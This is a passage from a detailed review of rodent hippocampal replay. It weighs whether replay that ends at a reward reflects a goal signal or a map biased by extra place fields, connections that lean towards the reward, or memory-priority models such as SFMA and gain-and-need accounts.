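The comparison of rates is imprecise. The uncertainty on the goal's rate is 36.9 spikes per second across eight sessions. These sessions had between 80 and 263 recorded cells each, and a session with three times as many cells has a higher total rate. Comparing the goal with other wells within each session would remove the variation due to cell count. The result is hard to reconcile with a doubling at the goal, like the one in the ring-shaped water maze, but a 25% excess could easily have gone undetected.

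On some mazes the extra place fields are far from the reward. In *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations*, Grieves, Wood and Dudchenko (2016) trained eight rats to run from a start box to one of three goal boxes along four partly overlapping routes, two of which led to the central box. Food stayed in one box for at least 11 trials and then moved. They recorded 377 place cells and divided the maze into 14 sectors. The start of the maze had the most active cells, and the number fell steadily with distance from it (r = −0.78), although the food was always at the far end.

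If replay on this maze activated cells at random, the start would be the most common endpoint and the goal boxes among the rarest. Few tasks separate a goal from a biased map this clearly, because on most tracks the extra place fields are at the reward.

The same experiment also shows that extra cells can represent a route for reasons other than reward. Many cells in the shared part of the maze fired at different rates depending on the route the rat was about to take. Among 48 cells with a clear preference, only two fired at similar rates before the two routes to the central box, as a cell that represented the goal should. But 33 of the 48 preferred one or both of those routes, which were the ones the rats most often confused. Grieves and colleagues suggest that the extra cells help the rat tell similar routes apart.

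### Why the experiments disagree

Pfeiffer gives several possible reasons why extra fields did not appear at HOME. In most studies that found extra fields at the goal, the goal stayed in the same place between sessions, whereas HOME moved every day. Two earlier studies did find extra fields at goals that changed daily, but their rats began each day by checking the previous day's sites. Pfeiffer's rats had trained for 20 to 30 days and had learned that a previous HOME was never used again. The sessions may also have been too short for extra fields to appear.

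He also points to repetition on tracks, where an animal reaches the reward by the same path every time and activates the same cells in the same order, so the connections between those cells have many chances to strengthen. In the open arena, animals rarely returned to HOME by the same path.

Repetition alone can't explain the build-up. Rats on the hole board ran repetitive paths when cues marked the food, but no fields gathered there. Rats on the four-route maze repeated each route at least 11 times in a row, and the fields gathered at the start. Having to remember the goal isn't enough either, since Pfeiffer's rats had to remember HOME. The findings would fit together better if a build-up needed both a remembered goal and repeated approaches along similar paths, but the four-route maze also met both conditions. The difficulty of choosing between routes in that maze may have made fields gather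 at the start instead.

Some of the disagreement may come from what the animal does at the goal. O'Keefe and Krupic's review describes experiments in which rats had to wait in an unmarked zone of an open field before food dropped somewhere else. With a two-second wait, 84 per cent of place cells fired in the zone as well as in their main field, starting several hundred milliseconds after the rat arrived. A similar experiment with a one-second wait found no such firing. Another study used two goals, both away from where the rat received its food. The goals had no extra fields, and activity there depended on location or behaviour but not on the reward's value. Whether a goal seems over-represented can therefore depend on whether the experimenter includes the waiting period.

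### Cells that follow the reward

Some cells active at the reward may not be ordinary place cells, though a count of fields treats them all as such. Gauthier and Tank (2018), in *A Dedicated Population for Reward Coding in the Hippocampus*, trained mice in a virtual environment where the site of a hidden reward changed. When the reward moved, place cells kept their fields, but the fields of a small group of "reward cells" moved with it. In a second environment, where the place cells took up unrelated fields, the same reward cells were active at the reward. The mice's anticipatory behaviour, such as slowing down, did not explain the reward cells' activity. O'Keefe and Krupic put the group at about 5 per cent of the cells in CA1 or in the subiculum, its main output region.

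Reward cells complicate the distinction between a goal signal and a biased map. They meet one requirement for a goal signal because they change with the target while the place cells stay the same. But they are usually active when the animal is at or near the reward. To direct a replay that starts across the arena, they would have to be active during that replay and influence which place cells fire next; otherwise, they only add to the cells that a ripple can activate.

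The decoder has no separate category for reward cells, so it treats a spike from one as evidence that the replay has reached the reward. If the reward moves halfway through a session, and the experimenter calculates the fields from the whole session, a reward cell will appear to have fields at both sites. Its spikes will then bias the decoded path towards the old site as well as the new one.

Other experiments suggest that the group is less separate than its name implies. Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo (2025), in *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward*, also moved a hidden reward in a virtual environment. The fields of some CA1 cells shifted with it, keeping the same position relative to the reward. Together, these fields formed a sequence that covered the whole task, not just the reward site. More cells joined the sequence as the mice learned. A cell that always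 fires well before the reward would be more useful for directing a path than one that fires on arrival.

The part of the hippocampus being recorded also matters. *Different encoding of reward location in dorsal and intermediate hippocampus* compares the upper (dorsal) end of CA1 with its middle (intermediate) part, in mice that learned several reward sites over several days. In the intermediate part, the same cells fired ahead of the reward at different sites. In dorsal CA1, more place cells were active as the mouse approached the reward, but these were different cells at each site. Pfeiffer's recordings come from dorsal CA1, where a fixed group of reward cells may be small or hard to find.

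His counts suggest that it was small. If 5 per cent of his 1,188 cells had been reward cells with fields at HOME, and the rest had been spread evenly over the 36 wells, about 90 cells would have fired most at HOME, but only 44 did.

Activity at the reward can also fade with practice. Mohammad Yaghoubi, Mark Brandon and colleagues followed the same hippocampal cells in mice for several weeks (*Predictive Coding of Reward in the Hippocampus*, *Nature*, 2026). A mouse saw one location light up on a touchscreen and, after a delay, had to touch a different one. It then collected strawberry milkshake at the other end of the chamber (Petrova, 2026, *Hippocampal neurons shift their activity backward in time to anticipate rewards*).

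Early in training, many cells fired while the mouse was drinking. Over the following weeks, these cells fired earlier and earlier, first during the approach and in some cases as early as the correct touch. The share of cells tuned to the reward fell, and the share tuned to the choice and the approach grew. Changes in the mouse's speed or position did not explain the shift. One would expect this shift from a successor representation, in which cells come to fire at places that lead to their original one.

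If replays come from random activation and their endpoints depend on the number of cells at the reward, then after weeks of practice they should end there less often, and more often on the way to it. A goal signal gives no reason to expect this shift, because an animal that still wants the milkshake has the same target.

### How much the field counts can explain

Pfeiffer sorted his 1,188 place cells by the well at which they fired most. The goal well had 44 cells, compared with the 33 expected if the cells were spread evenly over the 36 wells. Pfeiffer did not use these counts to predict endpoints, but we can use them to calculate that a ripple that activated cells at random would end at the goal in 44 out of 1,188 cases, or 3.7 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent for an average well.

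Even this small excess may not be real. If the cells were independent, a given well would have 44 or more of them by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The eight wells around the goal had 235 cells, fewer than the 264 that an even spread would give. With the goal included, the total was 279 cells against an expected 297, so fields had not gathered in the general area of the goal. Measured by firing rates instead of cell counts, the goal's share is 2.9 per cent, barely above average.

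Pfeiffer and Foster's statistics give a rough minimum for the excess of endpoints at HOME. With 36 wells, P = 0.0007 in Grubbs' test means that HOME was about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. They recorded 2,028 events over two days. If all had been away-events, each well would have had about 28 endpoints a day on average. Chance alone would give these counts a standard deviation of about 5, so HOME would have needed about 48 endpoints, 1.7 times the average. The true ratio must have been higher, because many events were home-events and real counts vary more than chance alone would produce.

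Based on the field counts, the ratio could be no higher than 1.3. An excess that small would have needed more than 4,000 endpoints per day to stand out as clearly as HOME did. Random activation of the recorded cells therefore does not explain the 2013 result, even if the 11 extra cells at the goal were not due to chance.

In the 2022 data, about a quarter of the ripples that occurred away from the goal represented it. That share can't be compared directly with the 3.7 per cent because it includes paths that only passed through the goal. A metre-long path crosses the regions around three or four wells, so about a tenth of such paths would include any given well. A third more cells at the goal might raise that to 13 per cent. The observed share is still higher than expected, as in the endpoint data, but the baseline is uncertain because some ripples had no coherent path.

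HOME was late to appear in coherent replay, which is also evidence against field counts as the explanation for the bias. The rats already knew the arena, so any bias from the number of fields should have been present from the first trial.

Over-representation could still have a large effect elsewhere. On the hole board, where 20 per cent of CA1 cells have fields at the goals, random activation would end at one of the goals in a fifth of events. An experimenter who finds many replays ending at a fixed reward on a track should first check how many place fields are at that location.

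### Whether replay produces the extra fields

Replay may also cause the extra fields near a reward. Animals stop and drink at rewards, so many ripples occur there, and because of initiation bias these ripples activate cells with nearby fields. If activity in a ripple helps a cell keep its field, fields near the reward will persist while others drift.

Researchers tested part of this idea in mice that had to find three hidden water wells, which were in new places each day. Whenever a ripple began at a well, a pulse of light silenced some of the nearby CA1 cells for 60 milliseconds. After the learning session, 45 per cent of the silenced place cells had fields that no longer overlapped with their fields from before it, compared with 30 per cent of the cells that the light did not affect. This effect depended on the timing of the pulse, because fields stayed about as stable as those of the unaffected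 cells when the pulse came 100 to 300 milliseconds after the ripple was detected.

Fields could accumulate at the reward even if no cell is attracted to it. Suppose that cells with fields at the reward, which ripples keep active, move their fields in 30 per cent of sessions, that all other cells do so in 45 per cent, and that a field that moves is equally likely to land anywhere. The number of fields at each place stabilises when losses equal gains. Gains are the same everywhere, so the density of fields is inversely proportional to the rate of loss, and the density at the reward ends up 45/30, or 1.5, times that elsewhere.

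The excess of fields at a reward builds up slowly, from about 15 per cent after one session to nearly 50 per cent after several more. Extra fields would therefore gather at a reward that stays in place for weeks but not at a goal that moves every day, which is the difference Pfeiffer points to. The slow build-up also matches the selective stabilisation seen on virtual tracks.

However, the silencing experiment confirms only part of the account. The silenced cells lost their fields all over the maze, and those with fields at the goals were no more affected than the rest. The mice also had no extra fields at the goals to begin with. Ripples at the reward seem to have stabilised the whole map, but the calculation depends on them favouring cells with fields nearby.

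It is also unclear whether ripples are special in this respect. Schoenenberger, O'Neill and Csicsvari (2016), in *Activity-dependent plasticity of hippocampal place maps*, silenced cells in rats depending on the animal's location, without targeting ripples. The silenced cells' fields became unstable here too, while those of unaffected cells did not change. Any loss of normal activity might therefore destabilise a cell's field. Kovács, O'Neill and colleagues (2016), in *Optogenetically Blocking Sharp Wave Ripple Events in Sleep*, blocked ripples during rest after rats first explored a new environment, and a stable map still formed. If ripples do stabilise fields, those that occur while the animal is awake and at the reward may matter more than those in sleep.

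*Postsynaptic burst reactivation of hippocampal neurons enables associative plasticity* (2022) provides evidence that cells near rewards get more of this activity. It includes recordings from mice on a board with one new and one familiar reward site. Of the cells active in a trial, 44 per cent were active again while the mouse sat still at a reward, compared with 15 per cent at places without one. The reactivated cells also had higher peaks of activity. This is a correlation, and a cell that is highly active for some other reason would be more likely to fire both during the run and again at the reward.

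In the open arena, no clear excess of place fields appeared at HOME, so neither direction of causation can have had much effect within a day.

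## Links between places that lean towards the reward

The number of place fields does not explain why replay favoured HOME in the open arena. If the map caused this preference, the obvious candidate is the strength of the connections between place cells, which would affect T, the probability that replay steps from one place to the next.

### A slope in the connections

Pfeiffer's 2018 review begins with the problem of why recorded replays in open spaces trace a single path. If exploration has strengthened the connections between all cells with neighbouring fields about equally, a ripple that starts at the rat's position should activate every neighbouring place at once, then all of their neighbours, and the decoder would find a ring spreading across the arena. Inhibition between cells probably keeps the activity to one place at a time, but that doesn't explain which path it takes.

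Pfeiffer suggests that connections between place cells are stronger the closer the cells' fields are to a salient place, such as a predictable reward. Activity then moves towards the stronger connections in small jumps, timed by slow gamma, a rhythm of a few tens of cycles per second. When firing peaks within a cycle, cells with overlapping fields excite one another, which keeps the decoded position still. As firing falls, activity passes to the neighbouring group most strongly connected to the active one, usually the group nearer the reward.

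Two kinds of plasticity could bias the links towards the reward. In the first, a rat's brain may release more of a reward chemical, such as dopamine, as the rat gets closer to the reward, which would strengthen the connections near the reward most. The second works over seconds, unlike Hebbian plasticity, which requires two cells to fire almost together. One burst of activity at the reward could therefore strengthen inputs from cells whose fields the rat had just crossed.

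Either mechanism could explain why replays led to HOME along paths that had never earned a reward, because a slope gives every place a preferred direction. Pfeiffer acknowledges that the model leaves out inputs from the cortex, which can influence what the hippocampus replays. This is a serious omission here, because a goal signal could arrive through those inputs.

### How far a small lean goes

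Suppose a replay starts midway between the two ends of a track, d steps from each, and the reward is at one end. Each step goes towards the reward with probability 0.6 and away from it with probability 0.4, regardless of the steps before. The path reaches the reward end first with probability

P = 1 / (1 + (0.4/0.6)^d).

The formula holds because every path to the reward has a mirror image that leads to the other end. The path to the reward has d more steps towards the reward than away from it, and its mirror image has d more steps away, so the first path is (0.6/0.4)^d times as probable as the second. With d = 2, the odds are 2.25 to 1, and 69 per cent of paths reach the reward first. With d = 5, the odds are 7.6 to 1, and 88 per cent do. A small local lean therefore produces a strong endpoint bias, although no part of the network stores a target.

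However, such a path is slow, taking 19 steps on average to reach either end from five steps away. At one step per gamma cycle of about 30 milliseconds, that is more than half a second, whereas the events in the open arena lasted about a tenth of a second. If replay stopped after five steps, only 8 per cent of paths would have reached the reward and 1 per cent the other end. The odds would still be 7.6 to 1 in favour of the reward, because the mirror argument holds for paths of any length. An experimenter who kept only the paths that reached an end would therefore find a strong preference for the reward, even though most replays never reached it.

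The calculation also assumes that each step is independent, but Wu and Wei found that replay tends to keep moving in the same direction. If the first step fixed the direction of the whole path, 60 per cent of paths would reach the reward from any distance. Real replay probably lies between these extremes, so a lean of 0.6 is likely to be too weak to explain HOME. A lean of 0.9 would explain it much better, because paths starting five steps away would almost always reach the reward, in only about six steps.

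Activity can lean towards the reward even if the connections between places work in both directions. In hippocampal region CA3, a connection can strengthen regardless of which of its two cells fires first, so a run from A to B would strengthen the links in both directions. Activity at B would still tend to move towards the reward if the link ahead were stronger than the link behind. For activity to have a constant 0.6 chance of moving towards the reward at each step, each link must be 1.5 times as strong as the one before it, so the strongest of ten links would be 38 times as strong as the weakest. With a gentler increase, where the ten links have strengths of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, a path that starts in the middle still reaches the strong end first 78 per cent of the time.

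### A map of the animal's habits

The connections could also lean towards the reward without any plasticity that depends on reward. The successor representation, a kind of map from the theory of reinforcement learning, stores how often the animal can expect to visit each place in the future, with later visits counting for less. If T contains the step probabilities of the animal's own movements, the map is

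M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹.

Here I is the identity matrix, which counts the animal's current visit, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly later visits lose weight. The entry M(x, y) is the expected weighted number of visits to y for an animal that starts at x.

The formula has no term for reward, which affects M only because animals that know where the food is tend to walk towards it, and T records their movements. If a rat on a long track steps towards the reward with probability 0.6, and γ is 0.9, then from any place far from the ends, M predicts 1.56 visits to the next place towards the reward and 1.04 to the one behind. For places five steps away, it predicts 0.45 and 0.06. By the same mirror argument as before, the ratio of predicted visits k steps ahead to those k steps behind is 1.5^k, whatever the value of γ. If the connections between place cells reflect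 M, replay that follows them will tend to run towards the reward.

One experiment in Pfeiffer's review is hard to explain on this account. Rats explored a track and then received two mild shocks at one end. When they returned to the track, they stopped before the shock zone and turned round. During these pauses, replay ran into the zone they were avoiding. A map of the rats' current habits should lean away from the shock zone, unless it still reflected how they had moved before the shocks. Pfeiffer's slope fits this result better, because it leads towards salient places, and a place can be salient because it is unpleasant.

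Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, raise a more general objection. The successor representation helps with planning only while the animal's best behaviour stays close to its old behaviour, because a new goal requires different movements and therefore a different M. They propose a default representation, which records the expected closeness of places under a fixed default way of moving. In most of their simulations the default is random movement, so every available step is equally probable and the map doesn't lean towards the reward.

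The reward enters only when the animal plans:

exp(v*) = M P exp(r).

In this equation, M is the default representation, r lists the rewards at the possible goals, P contains the probabilities of reaching each goal from the other places, and v* is the value of each place. The animal favours steps to places with higher values but is penalised for departing from the default. In one choice between two options, the best compromise was to take the better option with probability 0.73. With the same fixed map, the method also came close to the route with the smallest total loss through a tree of seven successive choices with random losses. A map that doesn't lean towards the reward can therefore guide an animal to a goal quite well, as long as r supplies the goal.

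The two maps match the two readings of replay fairly closely. A network that samples paths from the successor representation would show biased sampling. If it sampled from the default representation with r steering the path, r would be a goal signal, because it specifies the target and can change while M stays the same. Without r, the default representation doesn't favour paths to the reward, so the model from Diekmann and colleagues, which uses this map, gets the preference from experience strength instead. But the default doesn't have to be random movement. If the brain used the animal's usual behaviour as its default, the links in the map would again lean towards the reward.

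Piray and Daw also find evidence against the successor representation in grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced points across a space. If these patterns came from the successor representation, as one theory proposes, they should keep changing as the animal's habits change, but recordings do not support this. The argument is about the entorhinal cortex, so the connections that replay follows inside the hippocampus could still reflect habits.

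### When cells and links are both biased

Real maps may have both extra cells near the reward and links that lean towards it. *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* simulates both with a two-stage model. The first stage combines signals from 600 grid cells and 600 reward-related cells into place fields. The second stage uses the sequence of places visited to learn how often each field will be active in the future, which makes it a form of successor representation.

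The simulated animal moved around a four-metre loop with a reward zone near the 3.6-metre mark, where place fields became denser. After 60,000 steps, the reward moved two metres, and the dense region moved with it. In a separate simulation, the animal moved mostly upwards through a square arena. The fields in the second stage stretched downwards, back along the animal's path, by 13 cm on average, compared with 3 cm in the first stage. When the model combined this map with the location of a reward, places below the reward gained value because the animal usually went from there to the reward.

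It is uncertain whether the reward-related inputs caused the clustering, because the simulated animal also learned to slow down near the reward, and the extra time there alone might have attracted extra fields. A companion simulation with objects was also run without the object-related inputs, but the reward simulation had no equivalent comparison. The reward-related cells move with the reward by assumption, so the model does not explain how the brain discovers the new location. The model also doesn't produce replay, so it is unclear how much each bias would contribute to where replay ends.

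### Dopamine and where replay occurs

If dopamine builds the slope, silencing dopamine neurons should weaken it. In *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling*, Kleinman and Foster (2025) silenced these neurons in the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a midbrain region whose dopamine neurons respond to unexpected rewards. In four rats, the neurons carried an artificial receptor that let a drug suppress them. Three control rats received the drug but lacked the receptor.

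The rats ran back and forth on tracks 1.5 to 2.5 metres long and drank 0.1 ml of liquid chocolate at each end. After 10 to 20 laps, the reward at one end rose to 0.4 ml, and after a similar number of laps it went back to 0.1 ml. On some days the track was familiar, and on others the rat was running on it for the first or second time.

Ripples became more frequent at the end with the larger reward, even with the VTA silenced. But on new tracks, silencing the VTA also made ripples more frequent at the end where the reward had not changed, which reduced the difference between the two ends by about two thirds. On familiar tracks, silencing the VTA had a modest effect on ripples.

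Reverse replay followed a similar pattern. On new tracks, when the rats received salt water instead of the drug, reverse replay at the end with the larger reward rose from about 0.1 to 0.7 events per minute. With the VTA silenced, it rose from 0.3 to 0.7 at that end and from 1.0 to 1.5 at the unchanged end, although the second increase was not significant. On familiar tracks, reverse replay was still more frequent at the end with the larger reward when the VTA was silenced. Forward replay did not change consistently in any condition.

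These results don't test the slope directly, because Kleinman and Foster measured how often replay occurred at each end of the track, not where it led. Reverse replay that starts at a reward doesn't end there, but it might still help build the slope. Kleinman and Foster suggest that dopamine peaks when the rat finds the reward and falls as reverse replay moves back along the path, so places closer to the reward would form stronger associations with it. If so, silencing the VTA on a new track should make later replays less likely to end at the larger reward. Testing this would require measuring where replays end when they start away from that reward.

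The results from familiar tracks are more relevant to HOME, because rats in the open arena also knew their surroundings. They suggest that the VTA isn't essential for linking replay to a changed reward in a familiar place. Dopamine could still be involved, because most of the dopamine that reaches this part of the hippocampus probably comes from another region, the locus coeruleus. In familiar environments, fibres from the locus coeruleus are active just before a new reward location, which is where they would have to be active to produce a slope.

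In the reviews published with the paper, one reviewer doubted that the effects would hold in larger groups, because the study used few rats, the effects were small and the design was complicated. Another wanted better anatomical evidence of which cells carried the receptor, and more consistent drug doses and timing. Kleinman and Foster replied that the dose made little difference, and they replaced several statistical tests with ones that account for repeated measurements from the same rat.

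They did not measure how strongly the drug suppressed the VTA. Based on studies of other brain areas, they expected firing to fall to around 60 per cent of normal, and they argued that any reduction in the dopamine difference between the two ends was enough for their conclusions. This argument is reasonable for the effect they found on new tracks, but weaker for the result on familiar tracks, where the remaining dopamine might have been sufficient.

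The reverse replay result on new tracks should also be read with caution, because it includes only eight sessions with the VTA silenced. In those sessions, even during laps when both ends gave the same amount of reward, reverse replay was about three times as frequent at the unchanged end as at the other. Some of those laps came after the larger reward had ended, so the difference could be an after-effect, but it could also be chance.

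### New barriers, mostly the same place fields

Links that lean towards the reward could explain HOME only if links can change within a session. The best evidence on whether they can comes from Widloski and Foster (2022), in *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*. Four rats searched for chocolate in a 90 cm square arena with nine wells, one of which was the Home well for that session. Before each session, the experimenters rearranged six transparent, barred barriers among twelve slots and chose a new Home well. Some rats completed more than 90 sessions, with up to three in a day.

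Replays that started at other wells again ended at Home more often than elsewhere. They also went around the barriers. For each session, Widloski and Foster scored how well the replayed paths fit the actual barrier layout and each of the other 923 possible layouts. In 27 of 31 sessions, the actual layout scored higher than at least 95 per cent of the alternatives. The replays adapted to the layout early in the session, although the rats had already experienced dozens of conflicting layouts in the same arena.

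Widloski and Foster also measured how long activity took to get from one place to another, without requiring a continuous decoded path between them. Activity took longer to pass between places on opposite sides of a barrier. They ran this analysis to address the possibility that replay only appeared to avoid the barriers because few place fields lay close to them. It covered about ten times as many spikes as the replays did.

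Most place fields did not change in the same way. Between consecutive sessions, 58 per cent of comparisons of individual cells' fields met the criterion for stability, as did 87 per cent of comparisons of the whole population's firing at a given place. The criterion was not very strict, since a field only had to resemble its earlier version more closely than 95 per cent of randomly matched fields did. But activity still avoided crossing barriers when Widloski and Foster used only the stable cells, so the unstable cells are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Many unstable cells seemed to respond to nearby barriers, and their fields settled only slowly during the session.

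Widloski and Foster find it attractive to suppose that the connections between cells change quickly while the place fields stay mostly fixed. They tested a version of this in a simulated network with connection strengths

W = λW_old + (1 − λ)W_new,

where W_old comes from an arena without the barrier, W_new takes the barrier into account, and λ is the share of the old strengths that remains. With a modest λ, most replays went around the barrier but a few passed through it, as a few real replays did. Remnants of old connections could therefore explain the exceptions. Widloski and Foster also consider it possible that other brain areas store the layout and influence replay from outside, which would leave room for a goal signal.

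This experiment is strong evidence against a lean that builds up over weeks, but not against one that changes within hours. Sessions were three to four hours apart, so any lean towards the previous Home had to fade or be overwritten within hours while a new one formed. The experiment also doesn't show how completely the old lean disappeared, because the main comparison averaged the eight wells other than Home. If the previous session's Home still attracted a few extra replays, the average would have hidden them.

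The barriers also limit how connections could lean towards the reward. If connections grew stronger with straight-line closeness to the reward, they would pull replay into walls. *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze* (2023) identifies a related flaw in earlier models, which set connection strength by the straight-line distance between two place fields and so strongly connect cells on opposite sides of a thin wall. A lean that forms as the rat walks to the reward avoids this problem, because the rat has to walk around the wall.

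Replay does not always adapt to changes in layout. In *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus* (2025), a new detour changed many place fields, and replay of the detour continued during waking rest after the detour had closed. So old links may persist when nothing forces the network to replace them. The rats in the barrier experiment, by contrast, had learned over many sessions that the layout would change.

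### What should happen when the reward is gone

Once the food has gone, links that lean towards the old reward should keep drawing replay there, whereas a goal signal should not. The difference should be clearest in pauses after the rat has given up on the old well but before the links have had time to change.

How long this period lasts depends on what caused the links to lean towards the reward. In a successor representation, removing the food does not affect the lean at first, because M records movements and not rewards. The lean begins to fade only when the rat starts moving differently, so replay should change after behaviour does. If dopamine caused the lean, unrewarded visits might weaken it sooner, even if the rat kept taking the same route.

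The change would also be slow to show up in the endpoints. Suppose each unrewarded lap removes a tenth of the remaining lean in the random-walk example. After seven laps, about half the lean would be left, and each step would have a 0.55 probability of going towards the old reward. Of the paths that started five steps away and reached an end, 73 per cent would still reach the old reward first, down from 88 per cent. For paths that started two steps away, the share would fall from 69 to 60 per cent. The old reward's clear advantage should therefore last longest in replays that start far from it. If endpoints instead depended only on the number of cells at the reward, the starting distance would make no difference.

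An experimenter would have to measure the share of replays that end at the old reward, rather than their number. If replay as a whole becomes rarer after a reward disappears, fewer replays will end at the old location even if the links still lean towards it as strongly as before. When Kleinman and Foster reduced the larger reward to its original size, ripples at the end where it was delivered quickly became less frequent.

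## Which stored experiences are selected for replay

Even if the links between places aren't biased towards the reward, replay can still favour it if the hippocampus retrieves some memories more readily than others. Theories differ on whether this depends on how familiar a memory is, how much reward came with it, or how much replaying it now would improve the animal's later choices.

### A priority for every stored step

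Diekmann and colleagues call their model SFMA, for Spatial structure and Frequency-weighted Memory Access. Its memory consists of single steps, each with a starting place, an action, the reward that followed and the next place. After replaying a step eₜ, the model calculates a priority for every stored step e:

R(e | eₜ) = C(e) × D(e | eₜ) × [1 − I(e)].

C is experience strength, which rises by 1 each time the animal takes the step. When a step earns a reward r, the strength of every stored step also rises by r times its closeness to the rewarded one. D is the stored step's closeness, in the default representation, to the step just replayed. I is inhibition, which jumps to 1 for all steps from a place that replay has just visited, then shrinks by a tenth with each further replayed step.

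Suppose a replay on a straight track has just gone from place 4 to place 5, and the animal has taken every step equally often. Place 5 has an inhibition of 1, so its priority is zero. Places 4 and 6 are equally close to place 5, but place 4 still has an inhibition of 0.9 and place 6 has none, so place 4 has a tenth of place 6's priority. Place 7 has no inhibition either, but it is one step further away. With the model's usual settings, closeness falls about twentyfold with each step if the default is an equal chance of moving either way. Place 6 therefore has the highest priority, and replay continues in the same direction.

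The model chooses the next step at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(9R) − 1, where R is a candidate's scaled priority. If the best candidate has a priority of 1 and another has 0.5, the best is 91 times as likely to be chosen. A moderate difference in experience strength can therefore determine where a replay goes, although it occasionally goes elsewhere by chance.

The model can measure closeness in two ways. In the default mode, it compares the places where two steps begin, which gives mostly forward replay before a run and reverse replay after it. In the reverse mode, it looks for steps that end where the last replayed step began, so replay runs backwards. Diekmann and colleagues suggest that surprising outcomes switch the hippocampus towards the reverse mode. Their simulated animals learned much faster in that mode.

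### When replay covers the route and when it covers the reward

To test how much reward affects replay, Diekmann and colleagues simulated 100 trials in a 10 by 10 grid with a reward in one corner. In one version, the reward had a weight of 1, so it strengthened the rewarded step about as much as taking the step did. Replay mainly covered the route to the reward and strongly over-represented the starting place. It over-represented the reward location mainly at the end of trials, when the animal was already there.

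In the other version, the reward had a weight of 10, and replay during sleep and at the end of trials over-represented the reward and covered much less of the route.

For example, if the animal takes each step of a straight route once per trial, the last step gains 1 from the run and about 1 from the reward. The step before it gains 1 from the run and 0.05 from being close to the reward, so the last step becomes about twice as strong. If the reward gains are multiplied by a weight of 10, the total gains are 11 and 1.5, and the last step becomes about seven times as strong.

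The model stores no current target, so the rewarded step keeps its strength even if the animal no longer wants the food or no longer expects to find it there. This biased sampling is enough to make replay over-represent a reward.

However, this simulation matches the open-field result less well than it first seems to. At the start of a trial, when the simulated animal was away from the reward, the higher weight had no visible effect on replay, which Diekmann and colleagues attribute to initiation bias. Yet these are the replays that correspond to Pfeiffer and Foster's away-events. The strength that a reward adds also falls so steeply with distance that it could hardly attract a path from across the arena.

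SFMA might still produce paths to HOME through familiarity. The rats returned to HOME from many directions, so their paths crowded together as they got closer. If paths converge evenly on a point, the number that cross a small patch is inversely proportional to the patch's distance from that point. For a replay five steps from HOME, the neighbouring patch four steps from HOME would then have 1.5 times the strength of the one six steps away. The model's choice rule would favour the nearer patch by about 20 to 1. The real odds would be lower, because the rats' searches added visits all over the arena.

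A more serious problem is that experience strength never fades in the model. After a day with 20 rewards at one HOME, replays would keep ending there the next day until the new HOME had built up similar strength. In the experiment, the excess of endpoints moved with HOME, so the model would need some form of forgetting to reproduce the result.

### Selecting the most useful memory

In an influential theory, replay selects memories by their usefulness. Antonov and Dayan (2025), in *Exploring replay*, explain that each replayed step updates the value of an action, meaning the later reward the animal expects from it. A step's priority is the product of its gain and its need.

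Gain measures how much an update would improve the animal's choices at a place s:

Gain = Σ Q_new(s, a) × [π_new(a | s) − π_old(a | s)].

The sum runs over the actions a available at s. Q_new is the value of an action after the update, and π_old and π_new are the probabilities of choosing that action before and after the update. Need is the successor representation's entry for s, which gives the expected number of visits to s from the animal's current position.

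Suppose a rat unexpectedly finds food at the end of a track and now gives the last step a value of 1. One place further back, the rat has been equally likely to go either way, because both actions had a value of 0. Replaying the step from there towards the food raises that step's value to 0.9, since later rewards count for slightly less. Under the model's choice rule, the probability of taking that step then rises from 0.5 to 0.99, so the gain is 0.9 × (0.99 − 0.5), or about 0.44.

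At the place before that, the gain is zero until the update gives the next place a value, and then the gain rises to 0.39. Replay therefore runs backwards from the reward, one step at a time, because each update makes the next one useful.

Before a run, need matters more than gain, and it is highest just ahead of the animal, along its usual route. The model can extend a forward replay by one step if that step is the best-valued action at the end of the path, so forward replays follow the current best route to the reward. In simulations with random starting places, replay concentrated near the reward even among forward replays alone. Gain and need can thus produce the preference that SFMA did not show in replays from a distance.

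### Whether usefulness is a goal signal

Action values meet two of the three conditions for a goal signal. They can change while the map of places stays the same, and they influence the next step of the replay. But they don't clearly meet the third, which is to specify the current target, because gain is high wherever an update would change the animal's behaviour, which may include places it should avoid.

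Replay of a shock zone has two explanations, neither of which requires the zone to be a target. In a simulation of a track with a shock at one end, replay went to the shock zone because the updates taught the simulated animal not to return there. In SFMA, this replay instead results from familiarity. Before the shock, the rats had spent 74 per cent of their time in the dark half of the track, which contained the shock zone, so their memories of that half were stronger.

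Gain also falls to almost nothing once the animal knows the best route, even though the animal still wants the food. This is hard to reconcile with the timing in the open field, where HOME appeared in coherent replay only after the rats' return paths had stopped improving, when gain should already have been small.

Need could still direct replay at that stage, but only if the model represented that the rat was about to return to HOME. If the model represents only the rat's position, need is the same before a search as before a return. Adding a variable for the phase of the trial would solve this, but that variable would be very close to a goal signal, because it would change from one pause to the next and alter where replay went while the map stayed the same.

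There are also doubts about the theory as an account of the brain, because the brain would have to know the effect of an update before making it in order to calculate gain. Diekmann and colleagues also found a problem in the published simulations. The model gives each update a tiny minimum gain so that replay continues when there is nothing left to learn, but the program adds this minimum for every step of a path, so longer paths get higher priority even if they are useless. When Diekmann and colleagues applied the minimum only once per path, the model became less able to produce sequences during simulated sleep.

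The theory assumes that the animal knows its surroundings completely, and Antonov and Dayan extend it to animals that don't. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between an option it knows pays out 51 per cent of the time and an uncertain one it expects to pay out 50 per cent of the time. The original theory assigns more gain to the known option. Their extension assigns more to the uncertain one, because trying it could reveal that it is much better. In an animal that is still exploring, replay might therefore lead to a place because of what the animal could learn there. An experimenter who saw many replays end there could easily mistake the place for a goal.

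### Memories that bring back their context

*A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* describes a model that produces replay without using values or a target. In this model, context is a running average of recent experience that gives older items less weight. As the simulated animal runs, the model links each place to the context at that moment. During rest, one place becomes active and brings back its context, which activates another place. Neighbouring places have similar contexts, so the sequence of activated places usually forms a path.

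In the model, reward has an effect only while the animal is learning. A rewarded item is linked to its context more quickly, but the learning rate for the places that led there stays the same. The context then retrieves the rewarded item more easily, and the item retrieves its context more faithfully. A larger reward at the end of a track increased backward replay in the model but not forward replay, as in recordings from rats.

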